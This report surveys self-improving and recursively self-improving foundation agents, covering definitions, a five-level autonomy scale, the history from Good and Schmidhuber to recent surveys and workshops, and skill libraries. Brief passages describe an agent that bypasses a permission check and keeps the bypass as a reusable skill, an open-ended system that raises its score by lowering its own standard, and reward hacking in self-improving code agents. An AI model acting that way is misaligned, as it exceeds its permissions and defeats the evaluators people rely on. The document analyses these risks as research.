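# Self-improvement as a design goal in research on foundation agents

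## What a foundation agent is and what it means for one to improve

A foundation agent is a computer program that runs a large pretrained model, usually a language model, in a loop, observing the state of a task and acting through tools until it has finished. Developers use such agents for software engineering, web navigation, scientific work and robotics. Early research aimed to help agents finish more tasks. Since about 2024, a growing share of research has pursued agents that get better at finishing tasks through their own work, and a smaller share has pursued agents that get better at improving themselves. Much of this work is called self-improvement, a term that covers everything from an agent making a second attempt at fixing a bug to one designing its successor.

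### The model and the harness

Suppose a coding agent maintains a software library for dates and times, and a user reports that appointments on the night the clocks change are off by an hour. The model alone can do little with the report, because it only takes in and returns text and keeps nothing between calls. The harness handles the rest. It is everything around the model that makes it an agent: the standing instructions (the system prompt), the tools, the memory, the library of stored skills and the code that decides when to stop. Many papers call it the scaffold.

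The survey *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (August 2026) describes how model and harness work together. The harness assembles a context from the user's request, stored memory and skills, the available tools and whatever the agent has observed so far. The model reads that context and returns a decision, such as opening the file that handles time zones. The harness carries out the decision, collects the result, stores a record of the exchange and assembles the next context. After a few dozen turns, the agent has reproduced the fault, edited the code and run the tests. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use the loop as the dividing line, so a model counts as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone calls it once.

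Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent at time $t$ as a pair:

$$\mathcal{A}_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t), \qquad \Sigma_t = (p_t, m_t, \mathcal{T}_t, g_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and $\Sigma_t$ for the harness, which consists of prompts $p$, memory $m$, tools $\mathcal{T}$ and control logic $g$. The agent's next action also depends on an execution state $X_t$, which includes things such as the plan it is halfway through and the error message it has just read. Only a change to the weights or the harness counts as a change to the agent, because they remain when the task ends and the execution state normally doesn't.

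Where one draws the boundary of the system also matters. Suppose the harness runs a draft against the tests and passes the error message back to the model. If the system is the model alone, that message is outside help. If the system is the whole workflow, its own computation produced the message, and the resources used to produce it count too. For this reason, *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) holds the boundary fixed throughout any comparison. In what follows, "agent" means the model and the harness together, so a company that improves its harness without changing the model's weights has improved its agent.

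### Retrying, changing the agent, and changing how it changes

Suppose a coding agent's first patch fails a test, and the agent reads the error and revises the patch so that it passes. The answer has improved, but the agent starts the next task with the same weights and harness and may make the same mistake again. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, a study of robot skills, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) state that ordinary retry is not self-improvement.

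Now suppose the agent writes down the steps that reproduced the fault (run the library across both clock changes in these five time zones), checks them on old bug reports and stores them in its skill library. It then starts the next task as a different agent. Ren and colleagues use "self-improvement" only for durable changes like this one, though such changes can be reversible. They describe two ways an agent can bring them about. It can edit its own harness directly, as here, or generate experience that a training procedure turns into new weights.

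Persistence can preserve harmful behavior as well as useful behavior. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) imagine two coding agents that find the same way to bypass a permission check. One uses it once and retains nothing. The other stores it as a skill, earns a high score with it and reuses it in later work, and a model trained on those records may inherit the shortcut.

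The agent could also change the rule that governs what it stores. Suppose the harness has accepted any skill that worked on three old bug reports. The agent goes through its records, finds that many stored skills never helped again, and rewrites the rule so that a new skill must also not worsen results on unrelated tasks. This alters the improvement procedure, the part of the system that proposes changes, tests them and decides which to keep. Gong and colleagues call a revision within one episode "local improvement", a retained change "persistent system adaptation", and a change to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit later updates "recursive development". *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of work on robots, draws the same distinctions and points out that where a change is made (weights, memory or code) does not determine which kind it is. A change to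 the harness code, for example, may alter how the agent fixes bugs or how it learns to fix them.

In this report, self-improvement requires a lasting change to the agent, one that the agent itself produces from experience and feedback and that makes its later performance better by some stated measure. Chen and colleagues use a broader definition. They call a system self-improving if it helps produce a better version of itself "or of its own outputs", which includes retries. Their definition follows the usage of the literature they survey, where the largest of their four technical categories, with 393 of 1,250 papers, includes both revisions of single answers and lasting changes to harnesses. This definition is reasonable for mapping the field but too weak for testing whether an agent has improved, since retries can succeed many times without changing the agent.

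### The update rule

*The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* puts all of this into one equation. It describes the full state of an agent system at step $t$ as five components:

$$x_t = (M_t, H_t, D_t, T_t, \mathrm{Imp}_t)$$

$M$ is the model and $H$ the harness. $D$ is the data system, which converts records of past work into material for training and evaluation. $T$ is the trainer, which turns training data into new weights. $\mathrm{Imp}$ is what the survey calls the improvement mechanism and what goes here by the name of improvement procedure. The rule is then

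$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Imp}_t(x_t)$$

The procedure in force at step $t$ takes in the whole system, itself included, and returns the next version of the system.

The survey divides each application of the procedure into four stages. For the coding agent, *diagnose* might mean finding from the records of failed tasks that many ran out of time because the agent ran the complete test suite after every small edit. *Propose* means drafting candidate changes, perhaps a tool that runs only the tests an edit could affect. *Evaluate* means running the altered agent and comparing its performance, cost, compatibility and safety with the previous version's. *Integrate* means committing the accepted change so that it persists in later rounds. Because the system's parts depend on one another, a new tool can be faster without improving the overall result, if the model was trained on the old tool's output format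 and misreads the new one.

Three kinds of system fall out of the equation as special cases. For a static agent, $x_{t+1} = x_t$, however busy it is with its tasks. To see the other two, write $w_t$ for the first four components together. An agent with a fixed improvement procedure obeys

$$w_{t+1} = \mathrm{Imp}(w_t)$$

with the same $\mathrm{Imp}$ in every round, so that the tenth version of the agent is what ten applications of one unchanging procedure make of the original. In a recursive system the procedure appears on both sides:

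$$(w_{t+1}, \mathrm{Imp}_{t+1}) = \mathrm{Imp}_t(w_t, \mathrm{Imp}_t)$$

Round five then runs under a procedure that round four may have rewritten.

The notation makes the distinction between the fixed and recursive cases look clearer than it is. An improvement procedure may use the agent's own model to draft proposals, so training that model further may improve the proposals even if no one edits the procedure. Whether this counts as recursive depends on whether the model, when it drafts proposals, belongs to $M$ or to $\mathrm{Imp}$, which the equation doesn't specify.

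### Five levels

In addition to the rule, the survey sets a grading standard modelled on the scale engineers use for driving automation. The grade depends on who proposes, applies and validates changes, whether the system may modify its own improvement procedure, and how widely the improvement carries over.

| Level | What the system does for itself | Its improvement procedure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
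| L1, manual improvement | Nothing; people make every change | In human hands | – |
| L2, assisted improvement | Proposes changes or supplies diagnostic evidence; people validate and apply | People maintain it | – |
| L3, programmatic self-improvement | Proposes, applies and validates changes to model, harness, data system or trainer | Fixed, or people maintain it | – |
| L4, bounded recursive self-improvement | As L3 | The system can rewrite it | One bounded domain |
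| L5, general recursive self-improvement | As L4 | The system can rewrite it | Broad and changing domains |

The agent that revised its patch until the test passed is at L1, even if it worked for hours unsupervised. The scale measures how autonomously an agent improves, and retrying a patch makes no lasting improvement to the agent.

The agent with the skill library reaches L3 if it proposes, tests and stores each skill itself. If an engineer reads every skill and decides which ones enter the library, the same software is at L2, which the survey treats as a precursor to self-improvement, not an instance of it. The level therefore depends more on how people and the software divide the work than on the software's ability, and a cautious company can deliberately keep a very capable agent at L2.

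The agent that rewrote its own selection rule looks like L4 because it can modify its improvement procedure. By the survey's definitions, though, a recursive system should also get better at improving, and an L4 system should show sustained progress within its domain. If the new rule is so strict that no skill ever passes it again, the agent has modified its improvement procedure but become worse at improving. Its code and permissions show what it may modify, but testing whether it makes progress requires an experiment.

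*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) sets out three questions for such an experiment: whether the system acts better, whether the new procedure teaches better, and whether the improved improver improves itself. The first is the familiar one, and an agent can easily pass that test while failing the other two. To test the second, the coding agent's developers could take two identical copies of the agent, give one the old selection rule and the other the new one, allow both the same number of rounds and the same computing budget, and compare the agents that result. The third is harder to test. The updated improver has to revise itself twice, once with the knowledge it has gained from earlier repairs and once with that knowledge frozen at its earlier state. The revision made with the added knowledge must do better on new failures than both the other revision and the improver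 that wrote them.

### Why "better" needs an evaluator

The equation $x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Imp}_t(x_t)$ does not require $x_{t+1}$ to be better than $x_t$. A procedure that deletes a random file in each round satisfies it. Gong and colleagues divide the same process into steps, which makes the difference between change and improvement easier to see. An updater generates candidate changes, a separate evaluator guides the selection of one, and a further step commits it. They add that this form does not assume that accepted changes improve either capability or safety.

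An evaluator is whatever signals that one version is better than another, such as a test suite, a proof checker, another model acting as judge, or a person. Chen and colleagues distinguish verifiers, which are guaranteed to be sound, from judges, which are learned or prompted and have no such guarantee. They include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement and trace the field's characteristic failures to the dependence on it.

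Suppose one version of the coding agent repairs more of the reported bugs, while another repairs fewer but never breaks working code. A test suite that counts repaired bugs ranks the first version higher, but the maintainer may well prefer the second. Neither is better overall until someone decides what counts. The same issue arose in a study by Bai and colleagues, in which a general-purpose model wrote and repaired programs for a simulated two-armed robot. A program qualified only if it succeeded in at least 95% of trials with no safety aborts. On the hardest task, every attempt scored between 78 and 95 successes out of 100, with 3 to 16 safety aborts. None qualified, although the best would have passed if success had been the only criterion.

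Chen and colleagues' survey also uses the evaluator to draw its main division. *Bounded self-refinement* improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. It tends to converge, and outsiders can check it. *Open-ended recursive self-improvement* changes the system together with the criteria or the machinery of improvement, so no fixed external standard remains. Chen and colleagues find that nearly all of the 1,250 papers study the bounded kind. One worry about the open-ended kind is that a system that sets its own standard can raise its score by lowering that standard. Schmid, in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes a less alarming version, in which the test gets harder each round but stays independent of the agent. This is a real alternative, but it leaves open who guarantees that independence once the system helps make the test.

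The word "bounded" has two senses here. In the five-level standard it refers to the domain, so an L4 system rewrites its improvement procedure but works within an area such as software repair. For Chen and colleagues it refers to the evaluator. The coding agent that rewrote its selection rule, while its maintainers' test suite stayed out of its reach, is bounded in the first sense. In the second sense it falls between the two definitions, because it changed its improvement procedure but kept an external evaluator.

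### Strict and loose senses of "recursive self-improvement"

Researchers disagree about how much a system must do to count as "recursive". Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems, found that everyone uses the term for feedback in which models' capabilities affect how models get better. Some, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any such feedback. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or for growth that needs no people. Because of this disagreement, the METR researchers stopped using the term for technical purposes and instead ask how strong the feedback is.

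*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects quoted definitions of the term, which vary even within one company. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic apply it to a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Clark, writing alone in the same month, allowed for both a "maximalist" version of that kind and a "prosaic" one, in which the AI laboratories' productivity speeds up at a compounding rate.

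Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, argues for a very narrow sense of the term. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, wrote about recursive self-improvement in 2008, he meant an AI that rewrites the algorithm it runs on. Current models have no special insight into their own workings, and Lermen expects that an automated researcher would mostly curate data, tune parameters and build training environments, as human researchers do. He thinks a system that understood itself could improve in fast cycles and might know how to preserve its own goals, whereas automated researchers would work more slowly and face the problem of aligning each successor afresh. He still expects them to speed up AI development substantially.

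That is a good reason to distinguish the two scenarios, but a weaker reason to withhold the term from one of them. The mathematician I. J. Good, who started the discussion in 1965, wrote of machines that design better machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets this as a feedback process in technological development, which could involve a mix of agents, people and automated evaluators. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky's own earlier definition depended on whether a change expands the system's capacity to improve, which does not by itself require the system to edit its own running code. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a still looser definition, in which the "self" is purely structural. AI contributes to AI research, and the resulting systems contribute more.

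Using "self-improvement" loosely also has a drawback, because the term can then cover almost any productive loop. Bai and colleagues call their method recursive because each version of a robot skill builds on the last. They specify that the recursion applies to the skill and not to the system that writes it, whose weights, prompts, tools and diagnostic procedure stay fixed. Five of their seven finished skills came from first drafts that already met the targets, so recursion contributed little in those cases. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in general terms that repeated optimisation does not establish recursive improvement, which means turning gains into a stronger capacity for further gains.

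Under Sunehag's still stricter criterion, a successor must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and such gains must continue along a sequence of systems. He also shows that visible acceleration is not enough to establish this. If AI tools let a laboratory use far more computation, progress can speed up in calendar time even though each comparable advance takes more total work than the last. That laboratory would be improving recursively in the loose sense but not by his criterion.

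From here on, this report uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean self-improvement in which the system can also change the improvement procedure, the condition that separates L4 from L3. We can check whether a system meets this middle sense of the term by looking at what it can modify, without first settling how fast AI will progress or whether people are still involved. The definition doesn't require the new procedure to produce better agents than the old one, and a claim that it does needs separate evidence. Several companies and many recent papers use the term more loosely, and the report notes where they do.

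## How improvement became a stated aim of agent research

### The aim before foundation models

Researchers wanted machines that improve themselves long before they could build foundation agents. Later authors often return to an argument in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, sometimes cited as 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, its successor could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good saw danger in this, but he also proposed building such a machine as a research goal, opening the paper with the claim that humanity's survival depends on building one early.

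He offered no method for reaching it. He started with a machine that already outdoes every human designer, and did not explain how a weaker program might begin to improve itself or how anyone would know that it had. In the following decades, some researchers in symbolic AI took a more practical approach, writing a program's problem-solving rules as data that the program could inspect and edit.

Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician, or AM, used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to explore mathematics. According to Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, some of these rules directed the program toward promising topics and experiments, and others rated its discoveries for usefulness and interest. AM stalled because it kept uncovering new fields without finding powerful new heuristics to suit them. Treating the study of heuristics as one more field for the program to explore seemed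 a straightforward remedy at the time. Lenat's next program, EURISKO, stored its heuristics as objects in the programming language Lisp, so that it could modify and test them as AM had done with mathematical concepts.

EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user. Ren and colleagues describe the user as the program's external evaluator, who interpreted its output and removed unproductive heuristics. The program therefore fits the five-level scale badly. It could rewrite the rules that governed its own search, as a system at L4 can, but a person decided which rewrites were good, as at L2. The user's role also makes the program's record hard to interpret, since a skilled user who keeps discarding bad ideas can make a mediocre program look impressive. The criticism goes back to the 1987 thesis of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the survey's twelve authors. He was proposing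 his own approach in the thesis, so the criticism comes from a competitor as well as a historian.

Schmidhuber's thesis applied evolutionary search to learning itself. The system he described would generate modified descendants of itself and evaluate them, evolving both solutions to problems and the learning procedures that produce those solutions. In a list of his publications, Schmidhuber (2017) labels the thesis "First concrete RSI". Whether it came first depends on how much of EURISKO one counts. The design does meet the condition for recursive self-improvement used here, because it leaves the improvement procedure open to change. Neural-network researchers soon took up similar ideas. Around 1991 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues gave a network's learning rule adjustable parameters, and in 1993 Schmidhuber published a network that learns to modify its own weights.

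### Two rules for keeping a change

A system that can rewrite itself can also damage itself, so it needs a rule for deciding which changes to keep. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) gave one in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*. Their learner runs once, without resets, and $R(t)$ is the total reward it has received by time $t$. Its policy governs which action it takes next, and some actions change the policy. Before each such change, the learner saves the old policy values on a stack.

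From time to time the learner stops to check its record. A successful check leaves a tag on the stack with the current time and the total reward so far. At a new check, at time $t$, call the time on the most recent tag $t'$ and the time on the tag below it $t''$ (or zero, if there is none below). The changes made since $t'$ survive only if

$$\frac{R(t)-R(t')}{t-t'} > \frac{R(t)-R(t'')}{t-t''}$$

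The learner must have earned reward faster since $t'$ than since $t''$. If it has, it keeps the changes and adds a tag for the current time. Otherwise, it restores the policy it had at $t'$, removes that tag and repeats the test on the next pair down.

Suppose the learner earns 10 units of reward in its first 100 minutes. At its first check, it finds no earlier tag and leaves one. It then changes its policy, and by minute 200 it has 30 units. It has earned 0.20 units a minute since the tag, compared with 0.15 over its whole life, so it keeps the change. It then makes a second change, and by minute 300 it has 42 units. It has earned 0.12 units a minute since minute 200 but 0.16 since minute 100, so it undoes the second change. It then tests the first change again and keeps it, because 0.16 is still above the lifetime average of 0.14.

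After every check, the surviving tags $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_V$ satisfy what Schmidhuber and colleagues call the success-story criterion:

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_2)}{t-t_2} < \cdots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_V)}{t-t_V}$$

Reward has thus come faster since each surviving change. Time spent learning and testing counts in this measure, so a change that takes a lot of computation and brings a small gain can fail. An early change also gets credit for the reward from later changes, because it may have made them possible. Since learning steps are ordinary actions in the policy, the learner can modify how it learns and can even learn when to run the check. But the inequality stays fixed, and the reward comes from outside the learner.

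The rule has a weakness that recent work on agents shares. It compares the learner only with its own past, not with an unchanged copy run over the same period. If the tasks got easier after minute 100, the rule would still attribute the improvement to the policy change. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the learner has to generalise from a single experience, the average reward since the change. They also point out that a learner can satisfy the criterion by never changing, and that the rule does not guarantee any particular rate of improvement.

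In one set of experiments, the learner searched through short programs made of elementary instructions until it found one that solved the current problem. It then made that program's instructions more likely at the same positions in future searches. With learning rate $\gamma$, the probability $P$ of a successful instruction became $P + \gamma(1-P)$, and the probability of each alternative at that position was multiplied by $1-\gamma$. With ten equally likely instructions and $\gamma = 0.1$, the successful one rises from 0.10 to 0.19 and the other nine fall to 0.09 each. This update isn't guaranteed to help with new problems, so Schmidhuber and colleagues applied the success-story check to it. They report that search time fell dramatically over a sequence of increasingly complex environments that the learner could only partly observe.

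Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from 2003, can modify every part of itself, including its theorem prover and the component that proposes changes. As Ren and colleagues describe it, the machine adopts a change only when it can prove that the change will raise its expected cumulative reward, taking into account all the further changes it might make later. The success-story algorithm relies instead on a record of the past. A bad change can't pass the Gödel machine's test by luck, but hardly any useful change to a foundation agent could pass it either. To adopt a new line in its system prompt, a coding agent would have to prove that the line will help with bugs nobody has reported yet, and no formal theory of language models, software and users could support that proof. Ren and colleagues treat the design as a theoretical ceiling. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, a coding agent that edits its own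 code, replaces the proof with tests.

Work on automating parts of AI design continued in the meantime. By 2017, researchers had trained controllers to propose neural-network architectures, and game-playing programs were generating their own curricula by playing against themselves. Ren and colleagues say researchers have recently returned to broader self-improvement because a language model can propose readable edits to a prompt or a function. Earlier systems had to search vast spaces of low-level instructions or raw weights, like the probability table above, and far more of their proposals were nonsense. This plausibly explains why the old aim became practical again, but it doesn't show how many researchers adopted it.

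### From completing tasks to choosing an update rule

Between 2022 and 2024, people building foundation agents mostly pursued the more immediate goal of getting a language model to finish tasks at all. A typical benchmark gave every agent the same list of tasks and reported the percentage completed. Some systems did keep something from one attempt to the next. In 2023, Reflexion stored written reflections on its errors and Voyager built up a library of skills. But a benchmark that gives each agent a single score can't distinguish an agent that started strong from one that improved along the way. The organisers of Lifelong Agents, a 2026 workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), began with this complaint. According to ICLR's description of the workshop, current agents excel at static benchmarks but struggle to adapt to changing environments.

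By 2025, survey literature was treating self-improvement as a subject of its own. *Advances and Challenges in Foundation Agents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a book by 48 authors first posted on 31 March, divides the study of agents into four parts: the components of a single agent, self-enhancement, systems of many agents, and safety. Self-enhancement here means how agents refine their capabilities and keep learning through automated optimisation. The book was meant to describe the whole field, and it treated self-improvement as being as fundamental as safety.

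In July 2025, Gao, Geng and colleagues devoted an entire survey, *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, to self-improvement. They object that earlier surveys treated agent evolution as a minor part of wider classifications, and they announce a "paradigm shift" from scaling static models to developing agents that evolve. They also state the new aim mathematically.

Let $U(\Pi, \mathcal{T}_j)$ be the score of an agent $\Pi$ on task $\mathcal{T}_j$. A conventional benchmark of $n+1$ tasks measures one agent throughout, so a designer looks for the agent that does best:

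$$\max_{\Pi} \sum_{j=0}^{n} U(\Pi, \mathcal{T}_j)$$

Gao and colleagues start instead with a given agent $\Pi_0$ and let it change after each task:

$$\Pi_{j+1} = f(\Pi_j, \tau_j, r_j), \qquad \max_{f} \sum_{j=0}^{n} U(\Pi_j, \mathcal{T}_j)$$

Here $\tau_j$ is the record of what the agent did on task $j$, and $r_j$ is the feedback it received. The designer now chooses $f$, the strategy that turns experience into a new agent. For the coding agent, the designer now looks for the way of learning from each repair that leads to the most repairs over the whole sequence, rather than the combination of model and harness that repairs the most bugs.

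A strong initial agent can get a high total on this objective without changing, so to tell whether $f$ helped, one has to run the same tasks with an $f$ that returns the agent unchanged and compare the totals. The formula also uses the same $f$ after every task, so it describes an agent with a fixed improvement procedure. In the terms used here, it covers self-improvement but not recursive self-improvement, although the survey's subtitle places the subject "on the Path to Artificial Super Intelligence".

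The definition that accompanies the formula is fairly strict. Like the definition of self-improvement used here, it requires a lasting change that comes from the agent's own experience. It also requires that the agent have some mechanism for exploring or starting to learn on its own initiative. Gao and colleagues relax these conditions in practice because they regard fully autonomous evolution as an aspiration. They set no fixed threshold for excluding early work, and they cover everything from "proto-evolution", which includes prompting with feedback, to agents that diagnose and reconfigure themselves. This is sensible for a survey of a young field, but it means the survey can count a method as part of the new paradigm even if the method doesn't meet the definition.

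The survey's first figure changed between versions. In the July 2025 version, the path runs from language models to foundation agents, then to self-evolving agents, and ends in artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical system that surpasses people across a wide range of tasks. In the version published in January 2026, the path ends in question marks. The caption still mentions superintelligence as a hypothetical destination, but it describes the directions beyond self-evolving agents as open. The revision kept superintelligence in the subtitle and in the last sentence of the abstract, so the new figure is best understood as a more cautious picture of the route. Both versions share the aim of building agents that improve through their own experience.

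### Two workshops, one year apart

ICLR held workshops on self-improvement in 2025 and 2026, and their descriptions show how much the meaning of the term changed in a year. The first took place in Singapore in April 2025. Its abstract, ICLR's *Self-Improving Foundation Models Without Human Supervision*, argues that models need more high-quality text than the internet supplies, so they should generate their own training data and learn from it. On their site, *Scaling Self-Improving Foundation Models* (2025), the organisers define self-improvement as this kind of training. They warn that the learned verifiers it relies on can fail in arbitrary ways, and that careless training can lead to model collapse, in which further training makes the model worse.

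Self-improvement here means improving a model's weights, and the model need not be part of an agent. The call for papers (ICLR, 2025) mentions software agents only towards the end, as one application alongside robotics, multimodal systems and mathematics. However, one of the four papers that the organisers picked for talks is "A Self-Improving Coding Agent" (ICLR, *Contributed talks 4x*, 2025).

A year later, in Rio de Janeiro, the workshop was called AI with Recursive Self-Improvement and gave agents more prominence. ICLR (2026) says that recursive self-improvement is no longer just a thought experiment, and gives as its first example language-model agents that rewrite their own code or prompts. The organisers asked for contributions on what changes in a system, when it changes, what drives the change, where the system operates and what evidence there is of improvement. They summed up their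 interest as "loops that actually get better — and can show it". On the workshop's website, ICLR (2026) calls recursive self-improvement a systems problem and says the field has plenty of ambition but is short of methods and measurement. Tencent and Meta sponsored the event, and companies have adopted the term for their own programmes, such as Sakana AI's RSI Lab.

The workshop accepted 110 papers: 4 for oral presentation, 21 as spotlights, 75 as posters and 10 short papers. Two of the oral papers, both listed in ICLR's *Oral Session II* (2026), are close to the stated theme. One is about learning better memory designs for agents, and the other, PostTrainBench, tests whether agents can automate the later stages of training a language model.

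Much of the rest is less closely related to recursive self-improvement. ICLR's *Accepted Papers* (2026) lists the titles of the other 106 papers, and only two contain the phrase "recursive self-improvement". Three are about unlearning, the removal of something a model has learned, and another is about estimating depth in video. In several more, such as "Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models", the word "recursive" appears to describe the design of a neural network rather than an improver that modifies itself. A title is poor evidence of a paper's contents, and workshops are usually generous about scope, but it would still be misleading to describe the list as "110 papers on recursive self-improvement".

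ICLR (2026) received a record 135 valid workshop proposals and had rooms for 40, so the workshop's acceptance is some evidence of interest in self-improvement. At least one other accepted workshop, Lifelong Agents, also listed self-improvement among its topics. However, the record number of proposals suggests that interest was rising across machine learning as a whole, not just in self-improvement.

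The book, two surveys and two workshops also come from overlapping groups of people, so they provide less independent evidence than five separate announcements would. Five names appear in the author lists of both Liu and colleagues' book and Gao and colleagues' survey. Four names from that survey also appear among the organisers of Lifelong Agents. Mingchen Zhuge is an author of the book and of Ren and colleagues' survey, and he organised the 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement with Schmidhuber and others. According to its abstract, that workshop builds on recent work on self-evolving agents. The 2025 workshop shares no organisers with the 2026 one, so the change from models to agents may reflect a change in the field or only a change in who wrote the proposal.

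### What the publication counts can support

Publication counts probably depend less on who makes the announcements. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 preprints from 2024 to 2026. About 925 of them (74%) date from 2026, even though the survey appeared in July of that year. A first search across seven topics, which they call the seed harvest, produced 871 papers, and a second, targeted search added 379. In the seed harvest alone, output rose from single digits per quarter in early 2024 to roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026.

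Chen and colleagues call their collection of papers a sample, not a census. The way they built their second search favoured recent papers, so they calculate growth from the seed harvest only. But the seed harvest has a similar problem, because each query returned papers only up to a fixed limit, and they acknowledge that such limits favour recent topics with many papers. More than half of the seed harvest comes from a single quarter. Some of that concentration presumably reflects growth, and some may arise because the queries missed older papers. The published totals don't show how much each contributes.

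The sample also includes about 54 papers from the second search, roughly one in seven, that only touch on the subject. Chen and colleagues counted these in the totals but cited none of them as evidence. One person checked the automatic classification. The median paper was only months old when the survey appeared, too recent for citation counts to show whether anyone had found it useful. Work inside companies is included only if the companies published it. The sample starts in 2024, which excludes earlier papers such as Reflexion and Voyager, so the curve cannot show when the rise began.

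A larger difficulty is that Chen and colleagues searched only for self-improvement topics, so their collection doesn't include a count of all agent papers. Self-improvement papers rose from fewer than ten a quarter to about 500, which is at least a fifty-fold increase. If agent papers of every kind had also multiplied by fifty, self-improvement would occupy the same share of the field as before. The collection supports the claim that the number of self-improvement papers grew very fast, but showing that a growing share of agent research took up the aim would require a count of all agent papers over the same period, gathered with the same search limits.

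### How much of the change is a change of label

A sceptic could accept everything so far and still doubt that much has changed. They could argue that researchers have wanted self-improving machines since the 1960s and have now attached a fashionable prefix to work they would have done anyway.

Ren and colleagues call self-improvement a foundational objective of artificial intelligence, which supports the sceptic's view that the aim is not new. A more recent predecessor is lifelong learning, the study of models that take on new tasks without losing what they have already learned. Gao and colleagues distinguish it from self-evolving agents partly by how it uses memory. Lifelong-learning methods use stored examples mainly during training, whereas a self-evolving agent uses its memory while it acts. This is a real difference in mechanism, but a researcher in lifelong learning could reasonably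 reply that both groups want a system that benefits from its past.

The vocabulary gives the sceptic more evidence. Chen and colleagues list eight common terms, from self-refine and self-correct to self-play and self-evolve, and find that they are used for aims with little in common. Ren and colleagues report both this problem and the reverse, where closely related methods have unrelated names. About a third of the 106 titles from the 2026 workshop contain a "self-" compound, such as self-distillation, self-localisation or self-correction. A quarter of the papers in Chen and colleagues' collection (318) are about evaluators such as judges and reward models, which developers can use to improve an agent but also for many other purposes.

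Research on self-refinement came to be described in more ambitious terms even as its methods became less ambitious. In early work, a model often criticised its own answers with no outside help. Chen and colleagues report that such papers have become rare, because models without external feedback largely fail to correct their own reasoning and can make their answers worse. Newer systems check their answers by running code, retrieving documents or calling a solver, a change Chen and colleagues call "a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability". Anyone measuring self-improvement by counting papers with "self-" in the title would see this change as an increase.

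The relabelling objection is weaker where researchers have changed what they set out to measure. If they had only renamed a task-completing agent, they would still report the percentage of tasks it completed. Gao and colleagues' objective requires a different experiment, one that measures a changing agent's performance over a sequence of tasks. PostTrainBench evaluates agents on producing a better model, which earlier counts of repaired bugs or completed web forms would not measure. The 2026 workshop also accepted papers titled "Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution" and "Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents". Researchers write papers like these to test others' claims of improvement.

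The objection therefore casts more doubt on the size of the reported shift than on its existence. Some researchers have adopted a different goal and begun to test for it. It is unclear how many, because the available counts mix their work with older methods under new names. A better count would take random samples of agent papers from 2023 and 2026 and record whether each paper's experiments follow successive versions of an agent or score a single version once. Somebody would have to read the papers, because a keyword search would not distinguish recursive self-improvement from recursive neural networks.

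## Agents that learn from their own experience: memory, skills and model weights

An agent can store what it learns from a task as notes and skills in its harness, or in its model's weights. Ren and colleagues describe harness changes as usually faster and easier to reverse, and weight changes as slower but more stable, with gains spread over many tasks. Both methods require a way to distinguish useful lessons from useless ones.

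### Notes and skill libraries

Reflexion and Voyager, both from 2023, are the usual starting points for the first route. In Reflexion, a model that fails a task writes a short reflection on what went wrong and starts its next attempt with that text in its context. From a failed test, the coding agent learns only that its patch was wrong. In its reflection, it might add that the patch converted the appointment to local time too early, which gives it something to act on in the next attempt. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, stores skills instead. Chen and colleagues describe its skill library as ever-growing, with each skill distilled from experience and reusable in more complex ones. In newer systems, a skill is typically a written procedure with some code attached.

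A note can fail because it is too narrow. In *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (2026), a small model wrote notes on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes. With prompts and rewards set up for repeated attempts at the same map, the model recorded the coordinates of the obstacles and a complete route, which don't help on any other map. With prompts and rewards set up for new maps, it recorded the rules and a general strategy. A note can also be too vague. For example, "Check time zones carefully" is too general to help fix any particular bug in a date library. Models often write poor skills. On the SkillsBench benchmark, model-written skills brought no measurable gain, while human-written ones did.

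A good note is also useless if the agent doesn't find it. If the agent files its clock-change procedure under "daylight saving", and the next user complains that a nine o'clock meeting has moved to ten, a search that matches on wording may miss the procedure. The harness could load every note into every task, but a large library would fill the context with irrelevant advice.

Harmful notes are worse than useless ones because they persist and, in a shared library, spread to other agents. Chen and colleagues cite work in which agents became less capable and behaved less safely as they evolved, even though no one attacked them.

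### Training a model to write useful notes

In most of these systems, the model has not been trained to write helpful notes. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) train it to do so in *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement*. They start from an existing harness, Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), in which one model plays three roles. The actor attempts the task. The reflector reads the record of the attempt, including its score and any error messages, and extracts an insight. The curator uses the insight to edit a playbook, a short list of tips that the actor reads before its next attempt.

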